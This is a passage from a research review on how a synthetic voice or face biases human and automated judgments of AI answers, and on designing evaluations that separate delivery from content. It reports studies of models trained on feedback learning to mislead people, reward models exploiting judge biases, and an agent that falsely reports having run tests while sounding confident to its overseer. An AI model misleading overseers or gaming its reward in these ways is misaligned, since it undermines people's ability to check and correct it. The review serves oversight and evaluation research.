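If the developer chose by content alone, the winner would on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than the model's average answer, which is the expected maximum of 16 random draws from a bell curve. If the developer chose by q + s, the winner would be the same distance above average on the combined score, but half of the variation in that score comes from delivery. The expected gain in content would be 1.77 divided by √2, or 1.25 standard deviations. Choosing by content alone from only six answers would give about the same expected gain.

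For other values of λ, the gain in content is 1.77 / √(1 + λ²), and the gain in delivery is λ times that.

| Sensitivity to delivery (λ) | Gain in content | Gain in delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

Content improves even in the last row. Raters who care about delivery slow that improvement but don't reverse it, as long as delivery and content are independent.

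Content and delivery may not be independent, though. If careful answers tend to sound hesitant, giving a correlation of −0.5, the gain in content at λ = 1 falls from 1.25 to 0.88. With λ at 2 and a correlation of −0.6, the chosen answer would have content 0.22 standard deviations *worse* than the average answer. The chosen answer is worse than average only when raters care a great deal about delivery and good content usually comes with bad delivery. If better answers usually sound better, with a correlation of 0.5, the gain in content at λ = 1 rises to 1.53.

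### What happened with written answers

Training on votes about written answers has already caused similar problems. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. Evaluators have since introduced corrections for length, including the style control that Voice Showdown uses. Length bias may be a milder problem for spoken answers, since length swayed listeners somewhat less than readers.

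Assertive wording is a closer parallel to a confident voice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertively models wrote and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. They also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues then tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to check either a model's answers to questions about long texts or programs it had written. Nobody instructed the model to mislead people. After training on human feedback, it did no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. This was a loss of discrimination, as defined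 earlier.

AI models that judge text have some of the same weaknesses. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* that such judges can favour an answer for its length or its position in the pair, and a model trained on their scores may exploit this.

### What developers train speech models on

Several technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe training on human judgments of audio. When they specify what raters were asked, the questions are mostly about how the speech sounds, not whether the answer is right.

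For example, Alibaba used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the speech generated by its Qwen models more stable (*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) extends this to pairs of speech samples in many languages. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes building the pairs from human annotations, but does not explain what the annotators were asked.

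The design of these models limits the damage a biased vote can do. One part, the Thinker, generates the words, and another, the Talker, turns them into speech. Human preferences train only the Talker, so they can change how an answer sounds but can't train the Thinker to drop a caveat. The team instead trains the Thinker to answer spoken questions as it answers typed ones.

The Talker receives internal information from the Thinker as well as the text, and adjusts its prosody, loudness and emotion to the conversation. In principle, it could sound less confident when the Thinker's uncertainty is higher. If annotators always prefer a confident reading, preference training would tend to remove that difference in delivery. The Qwen team does not report testing for this effect.

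Other developers are more specific about what they asked raters. *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company StepFun that reads text aloud and edits the emotion or style of recordings. Annotators gave each of 20 versions a single score out of 5, based on correctness, prosody and naturalness. Because the model reads supplied text, correctness here presumably means following the text and instructions rather than being factually accurate.

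Yan and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 3 points. If annotators gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, every pair consisted of a 5 and a 1. They used these pairs, and others labelled by AI, to train a Bradley-Terry reward model that works directly on encoded audio. The wide gaps make the labels more reliable, but a single score can't show how much of the gap came from prosody.

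*AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. People judged edited recordings on how well the model had done the task and how good the result sounded, while automatic reward models guided training for ordinary speech generation.

Meta has gone further towards training a whole conversational model this way. For *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) collected 31,000 expert ratings of generated speech. Raters judged how expressive the speech was, whether the expression suited the context, and the speech's intonation, pacing, pronunciation, pauses and resemblance to human conversation. They used five-point scales on which higher meant better for everything except pronunciation. A more emotionally vivid voice therefore scored higher for expressive intensity, although raters judged separately whether the emotion was appropriate.

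The team trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train a speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. Human raters judged that the new version sounded more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original in 12%.

The reward also included scores for the words. Shen and colleagues had AI models, not people, label transcripts for qualities such as complexity of language, awareness of context and spontaneity, and a fixed rule combined the scores for sound and words into one number. They don't name factual accuracy among the qualities scored, and the human comparison covered only tone, pacing, intonation and naturalness. The result therefore doesn't show whether the more natural model differed in accuracy.

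When a developer combines separate scores like this, λ is partly a design choice. *EchoChat* (2026) makes this choice explicit by using a weighted sum of a content score and an audio score as its reward. The content score runs from 0 to 5 and is divided by 5. The audio score is 1 if the voice suits the user's emotional state and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, a suitable voice would add 0.5 to the reward, as much as raising the content score from 0 to 5. The content score measures how empathetic the words are, which suits a model meant to comfort people. A developer who copied the formula for medical questions would need to choose the weights much more carefully.

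Developers can also keep preferences about delivery from affecting a model's wording. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each training pair for emotion contains two spoken readings of the same text, and software picks the one whose emotion is closest to a human recording. Because the text is the same, the model can't learn from these pairs to prefer one wording over another, but it can still learn to sound more certain than it should.

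Researchers have also begun to train animated faces on human ratings. In *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (2026), annotators watched videos of an animated listener reacting to a speaker and rated the listener's empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. The researchers used a weighted sum of these scores to train the model with DPO. The listener doesn't answer questions, so the ratings can't affect the accuracy of an answer, but developers could use the same method on an avatar that answers questions.

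Such data also has a commercial market. In Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), the company Hume describes a benchmark built from more than a million human ratings of voice AI. Hume offers the same platform to AI laboratories to produce preference data and improve models through reinforcement learning. This is a product announcement, so it shows that the service exists but not how widely developers use it.

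The risk is clearest when raters vote on which complete spoken answer is better and those votes are used to train the words and the voice together. None of these reports describes that kind of training, and none includes a speech version of Jiaxin Wen's experiment. Such an experiment would train one copy of a model on listeners' votes and another on readers' votes, then compare how often each copy is right and how often people accept its mistakes.

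### Software that replaces the listeners

Listening takes time, so developers often have software judge speech instead. *Align-SLM* (2024) cites cost as its reason for not using human listeners. Its method transcribes the speech and has a language model judge the text, so delivery plays no part in the judgment. But software judges that receive audio can respond to delivery, though not always as people do.

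Huo and colleagues tested six such judges, four trained to assess speech and two general-purpose Gemini models. The judges rated naturalness or overall speech quality, not whether a statement was true. The researchers changed one feature of a recording at a time, and 15 people judged a sample of the same pairs of original and changed recordings. The table gives the average preference for the changed version, using the five judges that could compare two recordings and counting each of their ties as half a choice.

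| Change to the recording | Human listeners | Automated judges |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 61% | 58% |
| Richer wording with the same meaning | 55% | 71% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 41% | 53% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 22% | 40% |

People and software both favoured the louder of two recordings that differed only in volume. Replacing human raters with software would therefore not remove this preference. A developer can prevent it by setting all recordings to the same loudness.

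The judges' preference for richer wording is harder to remove. In one pair, the shorter sentence was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", and the richer one said the name Perth had "hence been used" for other settlements. Length alone did not explain the preference. The judges slightly preferred the original short recording to versions lengthened with silence or repetition, and they still chose the richer sentence 70% of the time when added silence made both recordings equally long.

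In the formula, the judges' 71% corresponds to a lead of about 0.9 for richer wording, and the listeners' 55% to a lead of about 0.2. A developer who replaced the listeners with these judges would reward wordier sentences much more, while labelling that reward as speech quality. Cho and colleagues' listeners wanted simpler language, so this would work against their preference.

Results for liveliness were mixed. Listeners preferred a neutral reading to a happy one, while three of the five judges clearly favoured the happy one. Listeners and judges both preferred neutral speech to sad speech, listeners more strongly. If these judges guided training, a model might become more cheerful than people want. However, the recordings were of speakers reading set sentences, and a happy voice may suit an invitation better than a sentence chosen at random. The listener figures are also rough because they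 come from only 12 to 18 pairs for each change.

The judges' explanations would not alert a developer to the problem, because they mostly used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody". One judge never mentioned volume, even though volume had changed its choices. Scoring one recording at a time could also hide the effect. One judge gave the louder and quieter versions identical scores but favoured the louder one when it compared them directly.

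Some automatic scorers miss faults that people find obvious. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that predict how natural listeners will find a recording. The recordings were in Japanese, in which the wrong pitch pattern can turn one word into another. When synthetic speech had the wrong pattern in most phrases, the average rating from 15 Japanese listeners fell from 4.00 to 2.16 out of 5, but no program's score changed by more than 0.1.

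Across 20 speakers, five of the six programs also gave clearly higher scores to lower voices, although average pitch had almost no relationship with human ratings. A developer who used one of these five as a reward to train a speech model could end up with a model that has a deeper voice but still mispronounces words. None of the programs was trained on Japanese speech, which may explain part of their failure, but developers routinely use them across languages.

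A reward model can also learn the wrong thing when its training labels are chosen for convenience. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, trained one mostly on pairs in which a human conversation counted as better than a synthetic version of the same words. The model picked the human recording in 97% of test pairs. But when people judged 20 random pairs from the test set, they agreed with the labels only 77% of the time. The model seems to have learned to recognize human speech better than it learned which speech people like.

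Lu and colleagues believe their model measures how expressive a conversation is for its type, because it could also recognise synthetic speech from software it had not been trained on. But they warn that another model trained on its scores might exploit features of the recording, and they advise against using their model in place of human judgment.

Hume found that automated judges agreed with trained raters most on questions with a clear answer, such as pronunciation, and least on open-ended ones, such as whether a voice suited an acting role. Training on the right data also helps. On conversations from a new system, scores from Shen and colleagues' reward model correlated with human ratings at 0.47, compared with 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.53, so the reward model agreed with the raters almost as closely as they agreed with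 each other, but it would also have learned any bias they shared.

In Broukhim and colleagues' study, AI ratings of spoken answers followed listeners' average scores fairly well, which seems more encouraging. But nearly all of those answers used one neutral voice, so the comparison mainly tested whether AI and people agreed about the words. They might still disagree when one answer is louder or more cheerful.

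Broukhim and colleagues also propose using AI ratings to decide how many people should judge each pair. When the AI scores for two answers are far apart, people tend to agree on the winner, so two raters may be enough. When the scores are close, the developer hires three. They estimate this would save about a third of the cost on the pairs that get only two raters. An AI judge's preference for certain voices would therefore affect how many people vote on a pair, but people would still choose the winner.

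## Whether hearing or seeing a speaker helps an overseer judge honesty

An AI agent might report aloud that it has run every test on a payment system and ask an overseer for permission to release the update. An overseer here means anyone who questions a model, reviews its account of its work or approves an action. Overseers may listen for hesitation, as they would with a colleague, but this helps only if false reports sound different from true ones and the overseer can hear the difference. The best evidence on whether people can do this comes from decades of experiments with human liars.

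### How often people spot lies

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies. The judges had no special training or lie-detection equipment.

On average, the people judging honesty were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards believing speakers.

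Overseers would probably hear far fewer lies than these judges did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, accounting for their even split of lies and truths. If 10 out of 100 reports were false, an overseer with average skill would doubt about 40 reports, of which 35 would be honest and 5 false. The overseer would accept the other 60, including the remaining 5 false ones. About 9% of the accepted reports would be false, compared with 10% of all reports, so the overseer's judgments would make the accepted reports only slightly more reliable.

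Bond and DePaulo also compared experiments by what the judges could see and hear.

| What judges received | Correct judgments | Statements they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Sound and picture | 54.0% | 56.3% |

People who saw a speaker without hearing them did hardly better than guessing. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read transcripts also did better than people who watched silent video, and accuracy did not differ reliably between transcripts, sound alone, and sound with picture. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the words.

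However, people believed speakers more when they could see and hear them than when they read a transcript (*d* = 0.32), though this result comes from only five comparisons. It fits the pattern of raters giving higher scores without getting better at telling honest speakers from dishonest ones.

A recent experiment found no effect of format on how accurately people judged honesty or how much they believed the accounts. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) randomly assigned 246 people to watch, hear or read eight accounts of an unpleasant experience, such as an accident or a crime. Half the accounts were invented. Listeners correctly judged whether an account was true 50% of the time, readers 49% and viewers 47%, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. True accounts scored 5.95 out of 10 for credibility and invented ones 6.05.

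Bogaard and colleagues preregistered their analysis, which makes the result more trustworthy. But participants couldn't tell the lies from the truth, so the experiment can't show whether sound or video would help with lies that people can sometimes detect. With about 82 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of around five percentage points.

Earlier results reviewed by Bogaard and colleagues are mixed. In one experiment with true and false confessions, people were least accurate when they could both see and hear the speaker. In another, people judged better from sound alone than from video, especially when the speakers had really done something wrong. In a third, which used emotional lies with high stakes, overall accuracy did not differ between video and transcripts.

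### People who look honest when they lie

Some people seem sincere to almost everyone, and others arouse suspicion even when they tell the truth. In *Sender demeanor*, Levine and colleagues (2011) identified 11 features that together make someone seem sincere, and found that different audiences, even in different cultures, tended to agree about who seemed honest. Levine says that for most people, an honest manner is unrelated to actual honesty.

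An example with invented numbers shows how this produces errors. Judges believe Anna 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time, whatever they say. If each tells one truth and one lie, the judges will be right half the time on average. If Anna only tells the truth and Ben only lies, the judges will be right 70% of the time and seem perceptive. If Anna only lies and Ben only tells the truth, they will be right 30% of the time. The judges are equally skilled in all three cases, and their accuracy depends on whether each speaker's manner matches the facts.

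Levine suggests that people do slightly better than chance because a few liars are very bad at lying. This fits the averages well. If 13% of lies are obvious and judges believe 61% of everything else, they would catch all of the obvious lies and 39% of the rest. That is 47% of all lies, which is what Bond and DePaulo found. But judges could also catch 47% if most lies gave faint cues, so the averages alone don't show which explanation is right.

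In a later meta-analysis, *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) examined whether people look for the wrong signs of lying or whether there are few good signs to find. They compared the behaviour that makes people seem dishonest with the behaviour that accompanies lying, and concluded that the main problem is that the signs are weak. Bogaard and colleagues cite an earlier review of 158 possible signs, in which nearly three-quarters were unrelated to lying and most of the rest were only weakly related.

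Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). If a polished voice makes an AI assistant sound capable, overseers may therefore take it to be honest too, especially since similar vocal features make people sound both certain and honest.

### Witness demeanour in court

Courts have long argued about how much weight to give a witness's demeanour, meaning their appearance and behaviour. The traditional view is that a judge who sees a witness has an advantage over one who reads the record. Counsel's *face value* quotes a 1919 Scottish appeal, *Clarke v Edinburgh and District Tramways*, in which Lord Shaw described the value of seeing a witness's manner, hesitation and "even the turns of the eyelid". Lawyers often cite the case to explain why appeal courts should defer to the trial judge.

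American courts trust jurors to judge whether witnesses are honest. Bond and DePaulo quote model instructions that tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

Many lawyers still share this confidence. Before his 2022 speech *Would you believe it?*, Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, polled about 200 people, and 85% agreed that demeanour may offer important information about honesty. In the speech, he reviewed the research on lie detection and, according to Legal Futures' news report *Leggatt*, concluded that demeanour does little to help judges or juries find the truth.

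In a 2020 family case described in New Law Journal, Mrs Justice Lieven had to decide whether witnesses needed to come to court or could give evidence remotely during the pandemic. She thought their demeanour would be more obvious in court but not necessarily more illuminating. The pressure of a courtroom might push some witnesses to tell the truth, while others might be less defensive at home. She had no evidence either way, so she reached no conclusion about which setting was better for getting at the truth.

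Supporters of live evidence can fairly object that lie-detection experiments differ from trials. A witness may have much more at stake than a student lying in a laboratory, which might make lies easier to spot. Bond and DePaulo found some support for this in 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed (*d* = 0.17), but none when they compared results across the whole literature.

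High stakes also made people look less honest in general. Judges who saw silent video believed 54% of statements from speakers with no special motivation, but 47% from speakers who had a reason to be convincing. Judges may therefore disbelieve a truthful witness who has a lot to lose.

Live questioning also lets a lawyer ask about a gap or contradiction as soon as it appears. But the lawyer doesn't need to see the witness's face to do this, and a transcript preserves the extra facts that come out. In 11 studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who talked with the speaker did not judge honesty significantly better than people who only observed. Questions that produce checkable details may be more useful. Bogaard and colleagues point to interview methods that draw out more information or let the interviewer compare a statement with independent evidence.

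*Handle with care*, a study of jury deliberation, notes that jurors may consider whether other evidence supports a witness as well as the witness's tone and confidence. It suggests that delivery is likely to matter more when there is little other evidence. The same probably applies to an overseer who has only a model's own account of what it did.

### A manner that someone else chose

People who argue for watching a witness assume that lying affects the speaker's body. A synthetic voice's manner comes from training and instructions instead, so a false statement need not sound different from a true one.

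An instruction can easily change how fast an AI voice speaks. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 22 synthetic voices from Google and OpenAI read the same 105-word passage ten times in a polite, formal style and ten times in a casual one. Every voice was slower on average when asked to be polite, and the difference was statistically significant for 19 of them. One of Google's voices took 48 seconds in the polite style and 33 in the casual one. An overseer who took the slower reading as a sign of careful thought, or of doubt, would be responding to an instruction in the developer's prompt.

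*From Delays to Densities* (2024) reports that the features that make a human speaker sound confident also make synthetic speech sound confident. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey of research on words such as "um", reports that synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident when they came in the middle of a sentence. A developer can therefore make a spoken report sound more confident by removing fillers, without changing the work it describes.

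In effect, a developer can give a model Anna's manner. A company that tests several voices and keeps the one people trust most will tend to choose a voice that people believe whether or not the answer is true. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because customers will probably also like that voice best. An avatar adds a face that fidgets or looks away only if someone animates it to, so by default it lacks the behaviour people expect of a liar.

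Familiarity with a speaker also helps less when the speaker is a model. In 21 comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that people who had already seen or heard a speaker judged that person's honesty correctly 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. The first group could notice when the speaker departed from their usual manner. An overseer who talks to the same assistant every day may feel equally able to judge its honesty, but an update or a new instruction can suddenly change its manner.

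This argument is an inference from how the systems work. It shows that a synthetic voice can completely hide the difference between true and false statements, but not that every system does so.

### Whether a speech model might reveal its doubts

Speech-to-speech models learn from recordings of people, so they might learn to hesitate when they are likely to be wrong. They can pick up vocal habits that nobody programmed. *ProsodyLM* (2025) found that a speech model spoke about 5% more slowly when it repeated a sentence to clarify it, as people tend to do.

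To hesitate at the right moments, a model would need internal information about whether its answer is reliable. *Local or Escalate?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such information in MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that can listen and speak at the same time. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just as it began to answer thousands of questions, and noted which answers were wrong. Without changing the model, they fitted a simple formula that predicts failure from that activity.

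When the predicted risk was high, the system passed the question to GPT-5.5, a stronger model. On the researchers' own set of 240 questions, the small model alone got 42% right. Passing on the riskiest half raised this to 69%, compared with 61% for passing on a random half. The eight-point difference shows that the small model's internal activity contained useful information about its mistakes.

The formula accurately predicted answers that were specific but wrong, which made up 70% of the failures, but it could not predict errors in multi-step reasoning. The model's uncertainty about its next word also barely predicted whether its answer would be right, so a voice that faltered only when the next word was uncertain probably would not help listeners much.

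He and colleagues did not test whether any of this information could be heard in the model's voice, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of that in 2025 or 2026. Other measurements suggest that the voice can currently carry only a limited amount of it. *SPEARBench* (2026) found that speech models' answers had a much narrower pitch range than human answers to the same prompts.

Developers could deliberately link hesitation to likely error. In the system that He and colleagues built, a high risk score triggers a recorded line in the model's own voice: "Hmm, let me double-check that—one moment." This hesitation is informative because the system uses it only when it expects the small model to fail. But GPT-5.5 then gives the answer in the same voice, so a listener who distrusted the answer because of the line would be applying the warning to the wrong model.

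*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence models state in written answers is only a partial guide to the confidence measured from their internal probabilities. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised the stated confidence without making it a better guide. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly by default, although explicit instructions and training help. It mentions pitch and hesitation as other ways a model might express doubt.

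*MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that allows a model to use fillers such as "uh" only when they match its actual confidence. Similar instructions might make a spoken answer more informative, but an overseer would still need evidence that the model follows them.

Even a voice that reliably expressed doubt would mainly help overseers find mistakes rather than lies. *Did you lie?* (2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false when it makes it. A model that claims to have run a test it knows it skipped is lying, but it may not be uncertain about anything.

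Language models that deceive in writing don't simply express more doubt either. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) had models play Werewolf, a game in which hidden "wolves" pretend to be ordinary villagers. The wolves used more words expressing certainty than the villagers did, but also more expressing uncertainty. Human ratings of how certain the players seemed didn't clearly differ between the two roles. The game was played in text, so we can't tell from it how a lying model would sound, but it gives little reason to expect a hesitant voice.

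### Which oversight tasks are most exposed

No experiment has compared how much a voice or face affects different kinds of AI oversight, so any ranking of those kinds by risk is an inference. The risk is probably greatest when overseers have little evidence beyond the model's own answers, must decide quickly and can't easily review those answers.

Live spoken approval often has all of these features. For example, an agent on a call might say that it has checked a supplier's bank details and ask whether to send the payment. The overseer may have only a few seconds to answer and no document to look at. Experiments with smart speakers suggest that people can miss errors in spoken answers that they would notice in writing.

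The model may also misjudge the overseer. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four leading voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*. The systems approved wire transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices, and enrolled people whose agreement was clearly sarcastic. An overseer who says "fine, go ahead" in a doubtful tone may expect the agent to stop and ask what is wrong, but these systems acted on the words despite the speaker's tone.

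A model's silence can also mislead overseers. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) examined five families of models that can listen and speak at the same time. A direct question or a pause made them more likely to start speaking, but a false statement had little consistent effect. So if an overseer describes the plan and the model doesn't object, the overseer shouldn't take this as confirmation that the description is correct.

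A sincere manner can also sway an overseer in interviews, particularly when the overseer asks why a model did something or what it would do in future, because there may be no record to check the answer against. Questions about past actions are safer if the overseer can compare the replies with a log. The overseer can also ask the same question in different ways and check the transcript for contradictions, which are harder to spot from memory.

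Overseers who read a transcript instead can still misjudge answers, because training can also make a model's wrong written answers more convincing, as Jiaxin Wen's experiment showed.

A model's voice or face is least likely to sway an overseer who is checking code, logs or sources, because the overseer can examine the evidence directly. If a model reports that all 40 tests passed but the log lists only 38, the overseer can see the discrepancy whatever the model's tone. The log has to come from a system that the model can't edit, because otherwise the overseer is still relying on the model's own account.

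The voice can still affect what a reviewer decides to check closely. Someone with 200 changed files to review can't read them all equally closely, and may spend less time on the ones that a calm, capable voice has described as routine. Choosing which files to read closely before hearing the model's account, either by risk or at random, would prevent this.

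## How to design evaluations that separate delivery from content

Evaluators can reduce the effect of voice on ratings of an answer's content by changing what raters hear, changing the questions, or adjusting the ratings afterwards. Each method leaves some effects of delivery in place, so most evaluations need several methods.

### Rating the transcript first

A rater can read the transcript, score its accuracy and only then hear the recording. If the software locks the first score, the voice can't affect it.

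*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar lock in collecting more than 120,000 comparisons of synthetic voices in ten Indian languages. Raters heard two voices read the same text and chose one. They saw six further questions, on qualities such as clarity and expressiveness, only after that choice was final, so they couldn't revise it to fit their later answers. When people rate AI answers, the accuracy score is the one to lock.

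*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a voice agent may say the wrong confirmation code or amount of money without the transcript showing the error. Evaluators therefore need to check names, dates and numbers against the recording. A transcript also loses meaning carried by tone, such as sarcasm. Raters may give it credit for headings and lists that nobody can hear, so evaluators should remove the formatting before rating.

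At the pace Broukhim and colleagues recorded, reading and listening to both answers in a pair would take about 215 seconds, 58% longer than listening alone. A rater who has just read an answer also doesn't hear it as a user would. Having one group read and another listen avoids this problem, and the difference between their average scores shows the effect of listening.

### Using one voice or several

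Evaluators can also have the same text-to-speech software read every system's answers, so that no system wins votes with a nicer voice. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) did this for five of the seven models that people talked to. The other two, including GPT-4o-mini-audio, generated their own speech. GPT-4o-mini-audio scored 3.69 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, while the text model GPT-4o-mini scored 4.51 with the shared voice. Nearly a third of the audio model's dissatisfied users complained of an inconsistent voice or language. Its speech may therefore have lowered its score, but the two models may also have given different answers.

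Playing every system's answers in the same voice takes little effort, but it still favours answers that are easy to read aloud. If the voice makes errors harder to notice, it does so for every system, so comparing the systems won't reveal the problem. Using a shared voice also removes the timing and emphasis that a speech-to-speech model produced, and the results may not hold for other voices.

Recording each answer in several randomly chosen voices makes the results apply more widely. In a pairwise test, the simplest approach is to use the same voice for both answers and change it between pairs, so that any general advantage of a voice cancels out within each vote. To learn how much the voices matter, evaluators can compare the same answer's scores in different voices. Using several voices requires more recordings, as well as more ratings to offset the noise from differences between voices.

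A few voices may not be enough to separate the effect of delivery from the effect of the particular speaker. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether speech models reply differently to people with different accents. The researchers used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six accents, with one male and one female speaker for each. This kept the words constant, but they acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the effect of an accent from the effects of the particular speaker or of flaws in the synthetic speech. An experiment that compares one warm voice with one flat voice has the same weakness.

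### Matching loudness, speed, start time and order

Differences in volume can also affect ratings. Huo and colleagues' listeners tended to favour the louder recording, and Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise researchers to watch for such differences. Equalising the volume with standard software takes a few minutes and is well worth doing. Evaluators studying expressiveness should match only the average loudness, because changes in loudness within a sentence are part of what makes a voice expressive.

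Software can also match the speed of recordings, although large changes may make speech sound unnatural. Evaluators can match start times by holding back the faster answer until the slower one is ready, as Voice Showdown does. This makes the comparison of answers fairer but hides a real advantage of the faster system. After this matching, voices still differ in pitch, accent and warmth. Cooper and colleagues warn that when systems use different speakers, raters may simply like one speaker more.

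Evaluators can easily balance order by playing answer A first for half of the raters and answer B first for the rest. Any advantage of position then helps each answer equally often, but it can still decide an individual vote. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had an AI judge compare each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdicts conflicted. Human raters would remember the first comparison, so evaluators need different people for each order.

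Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores on a continuous scale instead of simple choices. The scores are useful because they record how strong a preference is. Scores of 62 and 60 produce the same vote as scores of 90 and 20, but only the first result could easily have come from the order in which the answers appeared. Broukhim and colleagues make the recommendation partly because they believe nobody can correct a simple choice for order afterwards. This is a weaker reason, because researchers can estimate the average advantage of order from thousands of votes and remove it from a ranking, even though they can't correct a single vote.

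Developers who turn scores into votes often discard pairs of answers whose scores are close. Listeners scored the two answers in a pair closer together than readers did, so Broukhim and colleagues advise setting separate thresholds for text and speech, and for each way of producing the speech. Using each group's median score gap as its threshold would keep about half of the pairs for both listeners and readers.

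### Separate questions and the halo effect

Raters can also score accuracy and delivery separately. This adds only a few seconds per answer and lets raters who dislike a voice say so in the delivery score. But a voice they like may still raise their accuracy scores, because a good impression of one quality tends to raise ratings of others (the halo effect).

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each student one of two staged interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while the others found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the recordings, but his face and accent were the same. The students were unaware of the influence, and those who saw the cold interview thought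 their dislike of him had not affected their ratings of these features.

*Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* argues that halo effects don't distort every judgment, so evaluators have to test for them. A correlation between ratings is not enough to show a halo effect. In the study by Gan and colleagues, people rated 776 conversations with voice assistants, and ratings of naturalness correlated at 0.59 with ratings of response quality, which covered accuracy, safety, relevance and helpfulness. A halo effect would produce this result, but so would some models being better at both. The naturalness question also asked whether the assistant was suitably concise, so it was partly about content.

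Asking raters specifically about factuality doesn't separate content from delivery, because their ratings evidently reflect other things as well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people perceived longer written answers as more factual, while a measure of information density had almost no relationship with perceived factuality. The link with length was weak, though, and longer answers may contain more facts.

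The order of the questions matters too. Anand and colleagues could predict 86% of raters' overall choices from the raters' answers to the six detailed questions, and expressiveness and intelligibility were the strongest predictors. These may be the qualities people care about most. But raters chose an overall winner before they answered the detailed questions, and some may then have favoured it on every one.

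Evaluators can reduce the halo effect by asking about accuracy before delivery and by naming a specific claim to rate, such as the boiling point of ethanol. They can also have different people rate accuracy and delivery, so that one score doesn't influence the other. Accuracy raters still need a transcript instead of a recording, because the voice can influence them directly. To test whether it does, evaluators have to compare accuracy scores for the same words delivered in different ways.

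### Adjusting the votes afterwards

Style control is attractive for public rankings because it needs no new ratings. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and formatting to the formula behind the site's ranking of text models. The formula estimates how much each feature affects votes and adjusts the models' scores accordingly. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

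Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, which an AI model judged from the text. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A version for speech could add pace, pitch variation and loudness. But Arena warns that its analysis is observational, so the very positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

Stylistic features also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the French government's ranking of language models. When they considered headings alone, a one-standard-deviation lead in headings was associated with 22% higher odds of winning. When they also accounted for bold type, lists, emojis and code blocks, the figure fell to 9%.

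The adjustment can change a ranking a lot without making it more accurate. Accounting for formatting moved one Mistral model from third to 24th out of 116. But Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence, when comparing the rankings with outside benchmarks, that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings so that readers can see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

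If each system has only one voice, style control for speech can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the answers, because the two always occur together. Each system therefore needs several voices, preferably assigned at random.

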